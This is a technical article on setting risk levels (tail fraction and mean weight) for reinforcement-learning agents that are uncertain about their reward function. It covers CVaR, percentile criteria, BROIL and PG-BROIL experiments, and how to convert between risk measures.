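# Choosing and adjusting the risk level when an agent is uncertain about its reward function

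## Reward uncertainty and the criteria that need a risk level

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. For many real tasks nobody can write this function down reliably, so designers have the agent infer it from human evidence, such as demonstrations of the task or judgments about which of two behaviors is better. This evidence rarely singles out one reward function, and a course of action that scores well under most of the functions that fit the evidence may score terribly under a few of them. An agent can guard against those few, but it will usually score lower under the others. The risk level determines how much the agent guards against them, and somebody has to set it using one or two numbers.

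### Why the evidence leaves many reward functions standing

The usual model of the setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. The reward function R gives the number R(s, a, s′) for that move. A policy π is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The return G of one run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ below 1:

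G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Runs differ by chance, so a policy's score under a reward function r is its expected return v(π, r), the average of G over the runs the policy could produce.

Inferring R from people is the inverse of this problem, and it has many solutions. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any bounded function of the state, also leaves the best policy unchanged, because the additions cancel along a run except for a term that depends only on the starting state. No number of demonstrations from an optimal expert can therefore reveal Φ. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity remains for each common kind of evidence, even with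 unlimited data.

For comparisons, the standard assumption is that a person prefers behavior 2 to behavior 1 with probability exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two behaviors and β measures how reliably the person chooses. Under this model, the rate at which people get a pair wrong shows how far apart the two returns are. A perfectly consistent judge would reveal only their order, so doubling every reward would not change the data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) covers tasks that end on success or failure, where adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy without changing the predicted choices between equally long clips. The policy can change because a positive constant favors longer episodes and a negative one favors shorter episodes.

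Much of this uncertainty is harmless. If every reward function that fits the evidence has the same best policies, the agent can use any of them. Skalse and colleagues show that this condition holds for most kinds of evidence while the agent stays in the environment where it learned. The condition can fail badly in a new environment, because for a broad class of methods the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. Real datasets are also small. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm from five comparisons between demonstrations, none of which showed the arm entering a particular region. The reward functions they inferred always put a strongly positive weight on reaching the target, but their weight on entering the region ranged from −1 to +1.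 The average of these functions put a positive weight on the region, and an arm trained on that average spent 13.5 of 200 steps there, compared with 1.7 for an arm trained to hedge against the bad cases. Both figures come from three training runs with very wide spreads, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

### From many reward functions to a spread of returns

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the set of those that fit the data and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over this set. They use the worst case because they don't assume any probabilities over the reward functions in the set.

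A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to reward functions. It starts with a prior, multiplies each function's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed demonstrations or comparisons under that function, and rescales the products to sum to one. This gives the reward posterior, and each candidate function in it is a reward hypothesis. In practice, a sampling algorithm draws a finite number of hypotheses from the posterior. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) drew 2,000 in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Scoring a policy under each hypothesis gives 2,000 expected returns, which, with their probabilities, form the policy's distribution of returns, X. Each policy has its own distribution, so the agent has to rank distributions to choose a policy.

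The entries in the list need a common scale. The evidence may not determine the size of the rewards, so designers set it by convention. For example, Javed and colleagues rescale the weights of every hypothesis to unit length. Designers can also subtract the demonstrator's return from the policy's return under the same hypothesis. Brown and colleagues compared plain return with this relative measure in a small grid world with some cells of unknown reward. When they optimized only for the bad cases, the policy scored on plain return took a shortcut through one of those cells, while the policy scored on relative return avoided them all. A risk level therefore has a fixed meaning only once the designer specifies the quantity it applies to.

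### Four criteria and one gamble

Javed and colleagues also set a simulated robot the task of reaching a goal with grey regions in the way. The grey could be grass that is easy to cross, or grass that hides mud and holes. Let b be the value of crossing, with going round worth 0 (leaving aside the length of the detour):

| Value of crossing, b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
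| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The paper's printed formula subtracts b as if it were a cost, but the text describes crossing as favorable on average, which makes sense only if b is a gain.

Two of the criteria below need a tail fraction q, the share of worst cases counted as the tail. Here q = 0.10. A criterion's margin is the policy's posterior mean return minus its score under that criterion.

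| Criterion | Definition | Value of crossing | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average return over the reward posterior | +5 | 0 |
| Percentile (value at risk, VaR) | return that the policy reaches or exceeds with posterior probability 1 − q | 0 | 5 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | average return over the worst fraction q of the posterior | −270 | 275 |
| Worst case | lowest return under any hypothesis | −500 | 505 |

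The robot should cross under the mean criterion and go round under CVaR or the worst case. It has no reason to prefer either option under the percentile criterion.

The worst-case criterion doesn't use the probabilities, so a one-in-a-million hypothesis can determine the agent's choice. Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. The percentile doesn't account for how bad the outcomes below it are. The chance of a return of at least 0 is exactly 0.9, so the 10% percentile is 0, and it would still be 0 if the −500 were −5,000,000. CVaR depends on both the probability and the severity of the outcomes in the tail, which here gives (0.05 × −500 + 0.05 × −40) / 0.10 = −270.

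The standard way to compute CVaR comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, stated it for losses; for returns it reads

CVaR_q(X) = max over σ of { σ − (1/q) · E[(σ − X)₊] }

where (σ − X)₊ is the shortfall of X below σ, or zero if there is none. In words: pick a threshold σ, then subtract from it the average shortfall below the threshold, scaled up by 1/q. If more than a fraction q of the probability lies below σ, raising σ further costs more than it gains. If less than q lies below, raising it pays. The maximum therefore sits at the percentile, which comes out as a by-product. In the gamble, σ = 0 gives an average shortfall of 27 and a value of 0 − 270 = −270. A threshold of 40 gives −350 and one of −100 gives −300.

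A simpler definition is also in use, the average return given that the return is at or below the percentile. For the gamble, it gives the wrong answer, −90, because it averages over all outcomes at or below 0, which have a total probability of 0.3. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions, which Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed at first. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to discrete ones. A sampled reward posterior is always discrete, so the maximization formula is the one to use.

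An agent that maximizes CVaR alone gives no weight to how well it does outside the tail. Brown and colleagues, whose method goes by the name BROIL, therefore maximize a mixture:

λ · E[X] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_q(X)

The weight λ on the mean ranges from 0 (pure CVaR) to 1 (risk-neutral). At λ = 0.5, the crossing scores −132.5, so the robot still goes round. The risk level is the value of q, together with the value of λ when the criterion mixes CVaR and the mean.

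### Reward risk and outcome risk

All of these criteria deal with reward risk, the risk that comes from not knowing the reward function. Outcome risk comes from chance in the world or in the policy's own random choices. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments for unknown environments in general that also apply directly here. The first fixes one reward function and runs a policy many times, and the variation in return is outcome risk. The second draws many reward functions from the posterior and averages the policy's return over many runs for each one. The variation between those averages is reward risk.

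The difference has practical consequences, because v(π, r) averages chance away before any criterion applies. Suppose a policy stakes everything on a fair coin, winning or losing 1,000 under every reward hypothesis. Its expected return is 0 under each of them, so its CVaR over the reward posterior is 0 at every q. An agent could be extremely cautious about reward risk and still take that bet. Much of the work on CVaR in reinforcement learning concerns outcome risk with a known reward function, and its results do not automatically hold for reward risk. (Papers often use "epistemic" for uncertainty from lack of knowledge and "aleatoric" for uncertainty from chance.)

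### Why CVaR is easier to optimize than a percentile

A percentile is easy to explain to an operator, the person or organization that deploys the agent: "with 95% probability the return will be at least this much". Finding the policy with the best percentile can be hard. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this problem with uncertain rewards and known dynamics. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that it is NP-hard for general reward distributions, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time as problems grow. It can be solved efficiently when rewards are Gaussian.

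*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves an identity for one-shot decisions that helps show why maximizing the percentile is hard. The percentile equals the best worst case over all sets of possibilities with total probability of at least 1 − q. Maximizing it therefore means choosing both a policy and which hypotheses to ignore. With 2,000 equally likely samples and q = 0.05, up to 100 samples can be ignored, and there are far too many ways to pick 100 from 2,000 to check them one by one.

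CVaR involves no such selection. When there are finitely many states and the dynamics are known, a policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, and its return under any one hypothesis is a weighted sum of the entries. The expression inside the maximum is then concave in that list and σ together, so any local maximum is also a global one. This is what people mean when they loosely call CVaR convex. Brown and colleagues turn the whole mixture into a linear program, which they solved for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. CVaR is also never higher than the percentile at the same q, so a policy with a high CVaR has a percentile at least as high.

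When the dynamics are also uncertain, the return is no longer a simple weighted sum, and *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes its mixed objective for that case as NP-hard. For neural-network policies, Javed and colleagues follow an approximate gradient, and the convexity guarantee no longer applies.

### Notation, and the two numbers left open

Notation varies between papers, so their risk settings can't be compared directly. Here q is always the share of worst cases and λ always multiplies the mean. Brown and colleagues and Javed and colleagues use α for 1 − q, so their α = 0.95 is q = 0.05. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses α for 1 − q. Simeone uses α for q. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) calls α a "confidence level" but divides by it in the formula, so its α is also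 q. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for 1 − q, and their bad tail is the upper one because they count losses. Some authors put λ on the tail term instead of the mean.

The mathematics doesn't determine q or λ. Demonstrations and comparisons give information about what people want, but the resulting reward posterior is compatible with any value of either. Rockafellar and Uryasev mention 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as common confidence levels in finance, but convention in portfolio management is a weak reason to use the same levels for a robot. Brown and colleagues treat the setting as a matter of the user's risk tolerance. They contrast a car that meets an unknown object in the road, which should slow down or change lanes, with a vacuum cleaner on an unfamiliar floor pattern, which can carry on. Most applications lie between these two, and it is much less obvious who or what should set q and λ for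 them.

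## What the tail fraction and the mean weight each change

Lowering either the tail fraction q or the mean weight λ makes an agent more cautious. The two can be treated as versions of the same control in the special case where a policy's returns are normally distributed over the reward posterior, but treating them that way in other cases can be badly wrong.

### Where the choice switches

Take the robot that can cross the grey ground, at a mean value of +5, or go round it for 0. With q = 0.05 the tail contains only the hypothesis under which crossing is worth −500. A wider tail brings in milder hypotheses and dilutes that one:

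| Tail fraction q | CVaR of crossing | λ above which the robot crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −500 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | −270 | 0.982 |
| 0.30 | −90 | 0.947 |
| 0.60 | −25 | 0.833 |
| 0.80 | −6.25 | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Under pure CVaR, the robot goes round at every q below 0.9, and at q = 0.9 the "tail" covers most of the distribution. The mixture favors crossing when 5λ + (1 − λ)·CVaR is above 0, which means λ > −CVaR / (5 − CVaR). At q = 0.05 or 0.10, the switch to crossing happens in the last 1 or 2% of λ's range, so an operator could move λ from 0.1 to 0.95 without changing the robot's behavior.

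The size of a change in CVaR does not reliably predict whether the robot's choice will change. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the score for crossing by 230 points, but the robot still goes round. Near q = 0.9, changing q by one percentage point moves the score by about half a point, which is enough to change the robot's choice. Lowering the tail fraction below 0.05 has no effect, because CVaR already equals the worst-case score of −500.

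As q increases, the percentile criterion for this gamble jumps from −500 to −40 at q = 0.05, to 0 at q = 0.10 and to 40 at q = 0.30. By contrast, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* shows that CVaR, also called expected shortfall, changes continuously with its level for any distribution. A small change in q therefore changes a policy's CVaR only slightly, although it can still change which of two policies is chosen.

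The switching points also depend on the robot's alternatives to crossing. Suppose the detour is long and reduces the reward by 100, while the reward posterior for the grey ground and the operator's attitude to risk stay the same. A pure-CVaR robot then crosses once q exceeds 0.27, and at q = 0.10 a robot using the mixture crosses when λ exceeds 0.62 instead of 0.982.

Small problems with a sampled posterior generally show this pattern of long constant stretches and sudden switches. At a fixed q, each policy's score is a straight line in λ, from its CVaR at λ = 0 to its mean at λ = 1, so the best policy can change only where two lines cross. In the linear program of Brown and colleagues, q and λ appear only in the objective. An optimal solution can therefore always be found at one of the finitely many corners of the feasible region, and the same corner stays optimal over a range of settings.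 Brown and colleagues found only a handful of distinct policies when they varied λ in their grid world.

When the agent can hedge, the switches can be so close together that behavior seems to change smoothly. Hedging doesn't help in the gamble, because crossing half the time halves both the mean and the CVaR, so the robot should either always cross or never cross. But suppose there are two routes and two equally likely hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, a different route has a return of −10 and the other has a return of 0. At q = 0.5, either route alone has a CVaR of −10, while tossing a coin between them gives an expected return of −5 under both hypotheses, and so a CVaR of −5. Brown and colleagues found similar mixing in a machine-maintenance problem where both waiting and replacing parts had uncertain costs. The risk-neutral policy never replaced parts. At λ = 0, the policy always replaced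 them in the oldest machines and did so with some probability in younger ones.

Intermediate options have a similar effect. Javed and colleagues trained a simulated robot on the grey-region task with q = 0.04. It drove straight through the grey at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45 and almost entirely avoided it at low λ. The robot could choose any path, including ones that cut a corner of the grey, whereas the gamble offered only two options.

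### How the two settings divide the weight

For neural-network policies, the roles of q and λ are easiest to see in the training rule. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average in that state, and makes the better actions more likely. Javed and colleagues' version, PG-BROIL, has to do this for many reward hypotheses at once. Each update has four steps:

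1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the same recorded runs under every reward hypothesis, which requires no extra data from the environment.
3. Find the threshold σ from the CVaR formula. The expression is made of straight segments that meet at the hypotheses' scores, so it is enough to try each score in turn.
4. Update the policy using a weighted sum of the gradients under the individual hypotheses.

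The weight on hypothesis rᵢ in the last step is its posterior probability multiplied by

- λ + (1 − λ)/q, if the policy's return under rᵢ is at or below σ;
- λ, otherwise.

If the tail has probability exactly q, the weights sum to one, so the agent in effect trains on the average reward under a more pessimistic posterior. This posterior changes during training, because when the policy improves under a bad hypothesis, that hypothesis can leave the tail and another can take its place.

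Dividing the first multiplier by the second shows how much more a tail hypothesis counts than an equally probable one outside the tail:

ratio = 1 + (1 − λ)/(λq)

The tail's share of the total weight is 1 − λ(1 − q). Javed and colleagues used the first pair of settings below for a trash-collecting robot and the second for the robot arm trained from five comparisons. The other two pairs are for contrast.

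| λ | q | Multiplier in the tail | Multiplier elsewhere | Ratio | Tail's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 6 | 24% |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 8.65 | 0.15 | 58 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 20.8 | 0.8 | 26 | 21% |
| 0.67 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.67 | 6 | 40% |

How strict a setting is depends on λ as well as q. A tail hypothesis counted 6 times as much as one outside the tail for the trash robot, with q = 0.05, and 58 times as much for the arm, with q = 0.10. At small q, λ mostly determines how much of the total weight the tail receives, and q determines how few hypotheses share it. Cutting q from 0.05 to 0.01 at λ = 0.8 leaves the tail's share almost unchanged but concentrates it on a fifth as much of the posterior. The ratio of tail to non-tail weight doesn't fully describe a setting either, since the first and last rows have the same ratio but quite different shares.

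At λ = 0, hypotheses outside the tail have a multiplier of 0, so nothing corrects the policy if it gets worse under them. Once a hypothesis falls into the tail, its multiplier jumps to 1/q. Javed and colleagues found that training could become unstable when λ was close to zero, and thought this jump was the likely cause. They got similar results with the entropic risk measure, which shifts weight toward bad hypotheses smoothly, so the jump may not be the whole explanation.

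The published rule is also slightly inaccurate at the edge of the tail. With q = 0.2 in the gamble, the tail should contain the −500 and −40 hypotheses and half of the probability of the hypothesis worth 0, but the rule gives that last hypothesis full tail weight. *Expected Shortfall* describes the correction CVaR needs in such cases, which is to subtract the part of the borderline outcome that exceeds the chosen level. The discrepancy is negligible with thousands of samples but can matter with a few dozen.

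### The same level applied to return and to regret

In Brown and colleagues' grid world, cells are red or white, and the agent doesn't know the reward for either color. The one demonstration keeps to white cells and then exits. It doesn't cover the top-right part of the grid, where the shortest way out runs through red. With the same setting (q = 0.05, λ = 0), the agent took this shortcut when it optimized plain return and a detour when it optimized return relative to the demonstrator. (The paper calls the relative measure "baseline regret", although higher values are better.)

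It seems odd that the most cautious setting should send an agent across unfamiliar ground. Some invented numbers show why it can. Suppose that the shortcut uses one red cell and two white ones, that the detour uses six white cells, and that the demonstrator also crossed six white cells. Ignore discounting, and consider two hypotheses:

| | Both colors costly (white −0.6, red −0.8) | Mainly red costly (white −0.1, red −1) | Worse of the two |
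|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, return | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Detour, return | −3.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| Shortcut, relative to demonstrator | +1.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Detour, relative to demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When risk is measured on plain return, the worst case is a world where every step carries a large penalty, and the best protection is a short path. The demonstrator would also have done badly in that world, so subtracting the demonstrator's return removes most of the loss. The remaining risk comes from doing something the demonstrator did not do, such as entering red.

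With rewards that are weighted sums of features, the relative return under one hypothesis is

Σⱼ wⱼ · (nⱼ(policy) − nⱼ(demonstrator))

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j and nⱼ is the discounted number of times each of them encounters it. If the two numbers match for some feature, uncertainty about its weight drops out. Javed and colleagues point out that a mismatch creates risk in both directions: the policy may visit something that turns out to be bad, or miss something good that the demonstrator visited. An agent can still outperform the demonstrator where the posterior is confident about what is good or bad.

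On the relative measure, an exact copy of the demonstrator scores 0 under every hypothesis, so its CVaR is 0 at every q. It has the same role as going round in the gamble. A small q therefore pulls an agent toward imitation with the relative measure, whereas with plain return it pulls the agent toward whatever does least badly under hypotheses where every option scores poorly. The relative measure makes sense if the demonstrator is a competent baseline, but doing no worse than a poor demonstrator is weak protection.

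The choice of measure makes no difference at λ = 1, because the demonstrator's mean return shifts every policy's score by the same amount. The choice matters more as λ falls.

The assumptions behind the posterior also affect the result. At λ = 0, the agent scored on plain return also departed from the demonstration in one state. A reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper suspected a tie between two actions. The published explanation is that their model of the demonstrator, with a reliability parameter β of 10, allows for occasional mistakes. With a large β and the same q and λ, the policy matched every demonstrated action.

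### Converting between percentile and CVaR levels

An operator may ask for a percentile when the software optimizes CVaR. If returns over the posterior are normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the conversion is simple:

- percentile = m − z·s
- CVaR = m − s·φ(z)/q

Here a fraction q of the distribution lies more than z standard deviations below the mean, and φ is the standard normal density. CVaR at q = 0.025 lies 2.338 standard deviations below the mean, almost the same as the 1st percentile, which lies 2.326 below it.

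This near-equality matches a change in the rules for banks. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) to replace a 99% percentile with CVaR at 97.5%, or q = 0.025. It expected a "broadly similar level of risk capture", with more stable results and better coverage of extreme losses. *Internal models approach*, the chapter of the Committee's rulebook on capital requirements calculated with banks' own models, requires the 97.5% level.

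When every policy's returns are normally distributed, q and λ are interchangeable, because any two settings that give the same margin rank all policies the same way. The margin of the mixture is then (1 − λ)·φ(z)/q standard deviations. The trash robot's setting (λ = 0.8, q = 0.05) would give a margin of 0.41 standard deviations, equivalent to pure CVaR over the worst 76% of the posterior. The arm's setting (λ = 0.15, q = 0.10) would give 1.49, equivalent to pure CVaR over the worst 17%. Returns are normal for every policy if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the posterior over the weights is normal. The posteriors in these experiments may not be normal, so the equivalents are only a rough common scale.

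Li and Wang (2021), in *PELVE*, generalize the conversion. Their probability equivalent level is the smallest multiplier c, from 1 upward, at which CVaR with tail fraction c·q is no worse than the percentile at q. Shifting or rescaling returns doesn't change c, which is convenient when the scale of the rewards is only a convention. The shape of the distribution does change it:

| Shape of the bad tail | Multiplier c at q = 0.01 |
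|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.00 |
| Normal | 2.58 |
| Exponential | 2.72 |
| Pareto, a = 10 | 2.87 |
| Log-normal, σ² = 1 | 3.13 |
| Pareto, a = 4 | 3.16 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 4.00 |

In a Pareto distribution, the probability of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x to the power −a, so a smaller a means a heavier tail. The average loss beyond any percentile is a/(a − 1) times the loss at that percentile. For a = 2, the average is twice the threshold loss, however far out the threshold lies. For the average to equal the loss at the original percentile, the tail fraction q has to be multiplied by (a/(a − 1))ᵃ. This multiplier doesn't depend on q, but it rises from 2.72 for very large a to 4 at a = 2, and keeps rising as a approaches 1. Li and Wang prove that other distributions with power-law tails approach the same multiplier as q shrinks. The multiplier is tied closely enough to the distribution's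 shape that *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (2022) works backward from the multiplier to the distribution.

An agent rarely knows how heavy the tail of its reward posterior is. If an operator applies the normal distribution's multiplier of about 2.5 to a heavy tail, the result is more cautious than the percentile would be. The error in the score is smaller than one would expect from the spread of multipliers. Li and Wang calculate that, far out in the tail, CVaR at 2.5q exceeds the percentile loss by 26% for a = 2 and by 6% for a = 4.

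Sampled posteriors cause a harder problem, because they make the multiplier jump. In the gamble, the percentile just below q = 0.05 is −500, which CVaR matches with a multiplier of 1. At q = 0.05 the percentile jumps to −40, and CVaR doesn't reach −40 until the tail fraction is 0.4875, a multiplier of 9.75. At q = 0.30 the percentile is 40, which is above the mean, so no CVaR level can match it. Laudagé and Sass (2025) prove in *PELVE from a regulatory perspective* that the multiplier always jumps this way when a distribution is discrete, as a sampled posterior is.

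They also study a regulator who must choose one CVaR level for several insurers. When the insurers' results follow similar distributions, one level suits nearly all of them. When some have much heavier tails, any common level forces large changes on at least one insurer, and the method of choosing it matters. An agent comparing policies faces the same difficulty, because each policy has its own distribution of returns and so its own multiplier. A CVaR level that reproduces the percentile for one policy can be far off for another. An operator who cares about a percentile can use the conversion to pick a starting value of q, then sort the finished policy's returns under the sampled hypotheses and read off the percentile.

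## Fixing the level before training

Before training, a designer can use conventional values of q and λ, search for values that give good results, or calculate them from an easier decision, such as how often the agent may fall short. Javed and colleagues used conventional values of q and searched for λ, but their search relied on information that most designers won't have.

### Levels used in the PG-BROIL experiments

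Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on three tasks where the only evidence about the reward was a few comparisons between demonstrations. The last column below gives the tail's share of the training weight.

| Task | Comparisons | q | λ | Tail's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash-collecting robot | 3 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 24% |
| Robot arm | 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 87% |
| Atari Boxing | 3 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 73% |

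The trash robot should pick up trash in a white area and keep out of the grey border around it. Its reward is a weighted sum of three features: being on white ground, being on grey ground, and picking up trash. White ground was strongly correlated with the preferred demonstrations but wasn't the reason for the preference, and three comparisons were too few to show this. The posterior mean therefore put roughly equal weight on white ground and on trash. A robot trained on that mean gained little by collecting trash, and picked up 1.6 pieces per 100-step episode. PG-BROIL picked up 8.4, and the best of the four other methods picked up 3.4. Many reward hypotheses put a negative weight on white ground, so a robot that hedges against them can't score well by only staying on white ground.

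PG-BROIL also spent 0.1 steps per episode on grey ground, compared with 1.2 for the posterior mean. These figures are averages over ten training runs. In a separate comparison in the appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps on grey ground, so the gain in trash collected looks more dependable than the near-perfect avoidance of grey ground.

In Boxing, the features record whether the agent lands a hit, takes a hit, or keeps its distance. The posterior mean put a high weight on landing hits, which does not account for the risk of staying close to the opponent. PG-BROIL scored 23.9 (hits landed minus hits taken), and the best alternative scored 1.7. The robot arm's caution about the unfamiliar region did not reduce its time at the target. It spent 102 of 200 steps there, compared with 94.5 for the posterior mean, though this difference is far smaller than the spreads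 of 60 to 70 steps.

Hedging helped in all three tasks, but the settings have little in common. Both values of q are in the range that Javed and colleagues describe as common (0.10 or less), and they give no further reason for choosing them. They reduced the posterior to 20 samples, so the trash robot's tail at q = 0.05 was a single hypothesis. For the trash robot and Boxing, they report results for the best λ, which was 0.8 for the robot and 0.3 for Boxing. The tail's share of the weight was therefore 0.2 in the first task and 0.7 in the second. Even for the trash robot alone, replacing CVaR with the entropic risk measure lowered the best λ to 0.7.

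### Tuning without the true reward

For the trash robot, the "best" λ was the one with which the robot collected the most trash and spent the least time on grey ground. That is the task's true reward, which Javed and colleagues knew because they had designed the task, but a designer who has to infer the reward from comparisons doesn't know it.

The designer can't determine λ from the reward posterior alone. Suppose the designer trains a policy at each of several values of λ and scores them all by posterior mean return. Apart from training errors, the policy with λ = 1 will score highest, because it was trained to maximize that quantity. Scoring by CVaR favors λ = 0 for the same reason, and scoring by a mixture of the two favors whatever λ the designer used in the mixture. Simulation doesn't help either, because drawing hypotheses from the posterior, treating each in turn as the truth and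 averaging the results gives the posterior mean return again.

The trash robot collected five times as much trash with λ = 0.8 as with the posterior mean, even though, with a correct posterior and perfect training, no policy can beat the posterior-mean policy on average over the rewards that might be true. The posterior-mean policy can still do badly under a particular reward function, and the robot was tested under only one. Training problems may also have contributed. Javed and colleagues suspect that a robot trained on the single most likely reward function got stuck in a strategy of staying on white ground. The best λ therefore partly reflects the true reward of one task and the quirks of one training method, so it is a poor guide to how cautious an agent should be elsewhere.

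Searching over λ also favors the method being tested. Training on the posterior mean is the same as setting λ = 1, so the best of several values will rarely look worse than the posterior mean. The trash robot's advantage is much too large to be explained this way, but a small advantage found by such a search would be weak evidence that the method is better.

A designer could tune λ on a similar task with a known reward and reuse that value. This assumes that the two tasks need similar caution, but λ ranged from 0.15 to 0.8 across these three experiments, which gives little support for that assumption.

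### Starting from a guarantee

Under the percentile criterion, q is the probability that the return falls below the promised level. A designer who accepts one failure in twenty sets q = 0.05 and finds the policy with the highest 5th-percentile return. That return is the promised level.

Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed a percentile criterion for agents with uncertain models, along with a strategy for deciding when gathering information to reduce the uncertainty is worthwhile. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) also argues that a guarantee makes stakeholders less likely to be disappointed after deployment and lets them choose to gather more data or use a different strategy.

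The calculation is easy when the rewards are Gaussian. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, set out the version that Delage and Mannor used. Let x be the list of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Let μ be the vector of mean rewards and Σ their covariance matrix. The policy's return is then normal with mean μ·x and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx), so the best percentile comes from

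maximize μ·x − z·√(xᵀΣx)

over all lists x that the environment's dynamics allow. Here z is the same normal multiplier as in the conversion between percentile and CVaR levels: 1.28 for q = 0.10, 1.645 for q = 0.05 and 2.33 for q = 0.01. For q below 0.5 this is a second-order cone program, a type of problem that commercial solvers handle efficiently. Above 0.5, z is negative and the formula rewards uncertainty.

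The value of z depends on the normal distribution. Yu, Li and colleagues, in *A General Projection Property for Distribution Families*, derive the multiplier that a designer needs when only the mean and covariance are known, possibly with some information about the shape:

| What the designer assumes | Formula | q = 0.10 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | z | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.33 |
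| Symmetric with a single peak | (2/3)·√(1/(2q)) | 1.49 | 2.11 | 4.71 |
| Symmetric | √(1/(2q)) | 2.24 | 3.16 | 7.07 |
| Nothing about the shape | √((1 − q)/q) | 3.00 | 4.36 | 9.95 |

If the distribution is symmetric and single-peaked, a 5% guarantee requires only a slightly larger margin than it does for a normal distribution. With no assumption about the shape, the required margin is 4.36 standard deviations, which for a normal distribution would correspond to a failure rate of about 1 in 150,000.

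The robot's gamble on crossing the grey ground, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 118, shows how far off the normal formula can be:

| q | Actual percentile | Normal formula | Formula with no assumed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −147 | −350 |
| 0.05 | −40 | −190 | −511 |
| 0.01 | −500 | −271 | −1,174 |

At q = 0.10 and 0.05, the normal formula sets the lower bound on the return too low. At q = 0.01 it sets the bound too high, at −271, when there is a 5% chance of −500. The formula that assumes no shape never sets the bound too high, but two of its three values are lower than the worst possible outcome. The margin therefore depends on what the designer assumes about the shape of the posterior as well as on the accepted failure rate.

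Ruan and colleagues consider a designer who trusts the reward distribution only approximately. They require the guarantee to hold for every distribution within a distance θ of the estimated one, where the distance is the average amount by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary guarantee with a smaller q. In the normal case, with distance measured in standard deviations, their formula gives the following values for a guarantee at q = 0.05:

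| Distance θ | Value of q to use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.004 | 0.025 |
| 0.017 | 0.01 |
| 0.052 | 0.001 |

Even slight distrust has a large effect because only a little probability has to move. In the worst distribution at θ = 0.017, the 4% of probability just above the promised return shifts slightly downward. The designer now has to choose θ, which is harder to judge than an acceptable failure rate. Each θ corresponds to exactly one adjusted q, so Ruan and colleagues calibrated the adjusted q directly in their experiments. This brings back the tuning that the guarantee was meant to replace.

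They also give a statistical argument for using a percentile. In a test with heavy-tailed rewards, a decision maker had to pick the better of two actions using 1,000 samples of each. Comparing estimated 10th percentiles gave the right answer more often than comparing estimated CVaRs, and the gap was large for the heaviest tails. The percentile is more stable because it ignores how bad the worst outcomes are, which is also the main argument against it.

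### Starting from a target

Some designers will find it easier to name a return the agent has to reach than to name a probability. They can set that return as a target τ and look for the policy most likely to reach it. The probability of reaching τ is one of the scores that operations researchers call satisficing measures, after Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough.

If a policy's return is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, its probability of reaching the target rises with (m − τ)/s, the number of standard deviations between the target and the mean. Take three invented policies:

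| Policy | Mean m | Standard deviation s | Most likely to reach targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | above 5.6 |
| B | 7 | 2.5 | from 2 to 5.6 |
| C | 4 | 1 | below 2 |

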